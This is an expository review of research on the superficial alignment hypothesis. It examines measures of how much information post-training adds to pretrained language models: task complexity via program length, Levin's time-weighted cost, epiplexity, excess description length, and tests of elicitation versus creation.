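In the smallest of the four chess models compared in detail, with 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of reinforcement learning. In the three larger ones, with up to 680 million parameters, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, so gains in coverage that researchers have seen only in tiny models may not appear in larger ones. The better a chess model predicted its pretraining data, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning, and this also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. But the mathematics experiment measured only average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning also uncovers rare solutions in mathematics.

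## Measuring superficiality by program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the main attempt to give the superficial alignment hypothesis an exact meaning, in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well. Answering this doesn't require knowing what was in the pretraining data. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the model's weights must already hold most of what the task requires.

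### Definitions

A task, T, consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function S(x, y) that rates the output y for the input x. In grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

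The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it must include all the knowledge of English and arithmetic that the task requires, so it is presumably very long. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can read a model's weights, θ, which don't count toward its length. They define the information the model contains about the task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

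A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits can reach score δ on the task by using the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. A task is "complex" if C(T_δ) is high, so that no short program reaches score δ without the model.

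These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They allow for many inputs, and also for partial success, since a program that solves 90% of problems may be far shorter than one that solves them all. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the new quantity is uncomputable, so researchers can only look for short programs that work. The length of each one they find is an upper limit on the true value.

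### Examples, prompts and parameters as programs

In the new framework, the supporters' three kinds of evidence (prompts, few examples and few changed parameters) are three ways to write a short Python program. A prompting program stores worked examples and puts them before each question. A training program stores a small dataset, fine-tunes the model on it and then answers the questions. A parameter program stores an adjustment to the weights, usually at 16 bits per number.

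Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the script and everything stored with it, but not the pretrained model or any Python libraries. They compress stored text with the model itself, using arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits. If the program trains the model, the model gets better at predicting the examples as it learns from them, so later ones need fewer bits. The full set of 395,000 mathematics examples takes up about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example.

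The scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, which is a significant part of the total length only for the shortest programs. Program length doesn't count the work of finding the program, however many datasets and settings the researchers try.

### Results before and after post-training

The main experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The script must account for roughly half of that size or more. Reaching 78.4% took a program of 151 kilobytes, about 277 times as large. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

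Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on a small dataset did best at medium lengths, and stored weight adjustments did best among the longest. The three kinds of evidence therefore cover different parts of the same curve of performance against program length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialized weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used.

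| Model | Stage | Best GSM8K score | Program length beyond which the score hardly rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Pretrained | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B | Post-trained | not given | 10,000 bits |
| SmolLM3 | Pretrained | 58.4% | 50 billion bits |
| SmolLM3 | Post-trained | 82.8% | 10,000 bits |

They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. For Olmo3-7B, that program became about 500 times shorter, because the post-trained weights already contain the information the longer program had to supply.

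Both models' post-training included GSM8K training data, which the researchers note could explain part of the drop. They also appear to have taken the pretrained versions from before mid-training, so mid-training may account for much of the difference. SmolLM3 processed another 3.2 trillion tokens in that stage, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training. Its best score also rose by 24 points, which doesn't fit the idea that post-training only shortens the program needed to reach existing performance.

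### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a small number of examples saturates performance, and found that mathematics scores kept rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that some tasks may need a lot of information to reach very high scores, which is why their definition includes δ. Their own results show the same slow rise, and even their longest programs couldn't raise Olmo3-32B's score much above 78.4%. The team accepts that saturating the task may require considerably more information.

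The reply therefore doesn't dispute the critics' measurements but changes the claim being tested. The change is partly justified, because the original corollary did not require the best possible score. But the new claim is much harder to refute. It concerns "many" tasks, so a failure on one or two doesn't count against it. Even the full GSM8K training set would be a fairly short program by the new standard, since 395,000 examples fit into less than four megabytes.

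The new claim also drops the word "format". A 500-byte program that teaches a model to use headings counts the same as a 500-byte program that teaches it to check its arithmetic, so program length is irrelevant to the argument over format errors and reasoning errors. In effect, the new claim turns the small-data corollary into the hypothesis and extends it from examples to prompts and parameters. A short program may still work because the model learns quickly rather than because it already had the ability.

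The other reply concerns *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. That paper defined knowledge as superficial if retraining the output layer is enough to add it, and found that mathematics needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied its method to Olmo3-7B and found that it produced neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a change in the output layer can bring out.

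This is a good argument against using the output layer to measure how much information training adds. In Llama-2-7B, the layer's weights would take up about 2.1 billion bits, yet a prompt of a few thousand bits can improve a model's mathematics more. But the earlier study examined what kind of change post-training makes, not how much information it adds. Its finding that mathematics involves more than word choice does not rule out a short program.

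### Loose bounds and a missing threshold

Every measured length is an upper limit, so a large number may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are about the size of the model, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 48 billion bits, so the program evidently stores a complete set of fine-tuned weights. The dataset used to train those weights compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should therefore reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The paper's statement that a pretrained model may need gigabytes to perform well is probably too pessimistic.

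The choice of programming language matters more when the measured complexity is small. Changing the language alters every task's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can easily exceed 4,358 bits. If the program had to include the libraries that run a language model, it would be many times longer. Comparisons between two checkpoints are more reliable because both use the same language and libraries.

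Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose how short a program must be to count as superficial, so they report the whole curve of length against score. That is reasonable for a measurement, but it means two people can accept the same curve and disagree about whether the hypothesis is true. For Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, one could cite the 545-byte program that scores 72.2%, and the other could cite the fact that much longer programs do not score far above 78.4%.

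They also couldn't measure C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, although the hypothesis requires it to be high. The failure of randomly initialized models suggests that it is, but a short program of some other kind might work. We know only that C(T_δ) is no greater than the size of a model that does the task plus the size of the program that adapts it. For SmolLM3 after post-training, that upper bound is roughly 50 billion bits for a score of 82.8%. The model's contribution could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all of those bits.

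### Self-play and computing time

A short program can run for a very long time, and the definition puts no limit on running time. This matters in cases such as the game of Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with random weights and the rules of the game. It played against itself on 5,000 specialized processors, and 64 more trained its network on the results. After eight hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The finished system won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that had trained for three days.

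The rules of Go and the training procedure fit into a short program. With no limit on its running time, that program can train a network from scratch and then use it to choose moves. C(T_δ) is therefore small even for superhuman play, and by this definition a trained Go network contains almost no information about Go. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero to make the same objection to classical information theory. The network's weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy, and they argue that a theory in which the network learned almost nothing fails to capture what matters.

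The same problem arises for tasks that need a language model, so defenders of task complexity would not solve it by excluding Go on the grounds that the hypothesis covers only complex tasks. A program could use a pretrained model to read the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle, then train the model by trial and error for a month. The program would be short even if the model had to discover how to solve the puzzle entirely during training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' training programs already do a smaller amount of this kind of computation, since they fine-tune the model before it answers.

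Mathematics with a proof checker is an extreme case. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, note that a program could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs until one passes, without having learned any mathematics. They cite a classic result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, which says that a universal solver U can match any specialized solver A at a certain cost in time:

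T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

Here T is the time each solver takes on problem x, and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. If A takes 100 bits to describe, the universal solver may need 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as long as A. Achille and Soatto conclude that, for tasks with a checker, learning speeds up the search for solutions that could be found without it. They show that the largest possible speed-up is 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the training data shares with the solution.

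### Reinforcement learning as a short program

RLVR, which also depends on a checker, almost always yields a short program. A program that stores the problems, the random seed and the checker's one-bit reward for each attempt can regenerate every attempt and repeat the whole training run. The rewards for ten million attempts would add at most 1.25 megabytes to the size of the problems. If "short" means a few megabytes, RLVR will usually count as superficial whatever the model learns.

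Often the program can be much shorter still. The sail problem and its answer would fit in a few hundred bytes, and the program could generate and grade the attempts itself. If a computer can generate and check the puzzles, the program may not need to store any. The program really is short in both cases, but that doesn't show that the pretrained model could already do the task.

This objection applies less to the 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues, because using the finished 208-bit update requires no further training. But finding the update is much harder than storing it. The update has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, about 4 × 10⁶², which is too many to try one by one. Reinforcement learning found a good one only because it could improve the parameters gradually.

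An encrypted archive illustrates the difference. Reading it requires adding only a 256-bit key, so its owner can reasonably say that the information was there from the start. Without the key, the text is effectively inaccessible. Program length measures how much must be added once the key is known, but people who ask what a base model can do are usually in the position of a reader who doesn't have it.

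### Counting time as well as length

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out two standard ways to bring time into Kolmogorov complexity. One admits only programs that finish within a fixed limit. The other, due to Levin, combines a program's length and its running time in a single cost:

cost = length + log₂(time)

Two papers adapt Levin's version to language models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a fixed model to score programs, and *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) measures running time in the tokens a model generates while thinking.

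Levin's measure suits repeated sampling. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts and a trained model solves it on the first, the training saves 10 bits. But the measure counts only the logarithm of running time, so even very long computations add little. A run of 10²³ operations adds only about 76 bits, so the contribution of self-play in Go would still look very small.

A fixed time limit makes the shortest program for playing Go well much longer. If the program has one minute for each move, as in AlphaZero's matches, it has no time to train and must store the results of training, which take up megabytes. Task complexity could easily include such a limit by counting only programs that answer within t steps. Under a tight limit, prompts and the 13-parameter update would still count as short programs, but a program that trains on one example for 2,000 steps would be too slow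 to count. Researchers would have to report how the required length varies with both the score and the time allowed, because the choice of t would be as arbitrary as the choice of b.

Limiting the program's running time still doesn't account for the time needed to find the program. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with pseudorandom generators, which quickly expand a short secret seed into a long string. The string has low complexity even with a tight time limit, because the generator is short and fast. But someone who sees only the string can't recover the seed in a reasonable time and finds nothing to learn in the string.

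Their alternative, epiplexity, is meant to measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. For a dataset X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimizes

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever P can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it is close to zero for pseudorandom strings because no fast program predicts them better than chance.

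In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. With one rule, the model soon predicted the results almost perfectly. With another, it made no progress because it couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. With a third, it kept improving as it trained, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than with the other two. The three rules have equally short descriptions but gave the models very different amounts to learn, a difference that program length alone doesn't measure.

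Epiplexity would need some adaptation before it could replace task complexity, because it concerns how well a program predicts data, not how well it scores on a task. Finzi and colleagues define a version that takes an existing model as given and suggest using it to study what further data would add to a pretrained language model, but they leave that study to later work.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a particular training method gets out of a dataset, with the aim of telling elicitation from teaching. They add up the bits the model needs to encode each label just before training on it, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

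EDL = Σ loss before each update − n × final test loss

Suppose a model needs 3 bits for each of the first 100 labels and 1 bit for each of the next 900, for a total of 1,200 bits. The finished model needs 1 bit for each new label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 new labels. The difference is 200 bits, which is how much the model has absorbed. Random labels give a difference of about zero, since nothing learned from them helps with new ones.

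This measure depends on what a real training method achieves, whereas task complexity depends on the best program anyone could write. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to show rapid early gains that then fall off. But when a model has to learn several separate ideas before it can do a task, the information absorbed per example should rise for a while. They warn that learning a format also causes rapid early gains, and advise counting only the answer's tokens. The definition assumes a labeled dataset, so it doesn't apply directly to RLVR, where the model writes its own training text.

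Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test that does cover reinforcement learning. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a stated budget of sampling, search and further optimization. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviors in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set.

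They distinguish four cases. A behavior may already be common, and then training only makes it more reliable. It may be rare but appear under repeated sampling, and then reinforcement learning can amplify it. It may require a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes, so that training needs help from search, tools or rewards for partial progress. Or it may be out of reach until the model gets new information. The robot-sorting puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* seem to belong to the third case, because the model made no progress until the researchers rewarded partly correct programs.

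Part of Li and Liu's argument rests on a penalty that many reinforcement learning methods apply when a model moves away from its starting point. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps rare answers rare. But Morris and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their harder mathematics experiments and used no penalty on GSM8K. At 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, enough to make almost any correct answer dominate. The penalty hardly limits what such training could produce in principle. The practical limit is still whether the model ever writes the answer during training.

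Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it, so it is less exact than task complexity. Like pass@k, it also requires choosing how many attempts to allow, and whether a training run counts as creation or elicitation can depend on that choice.
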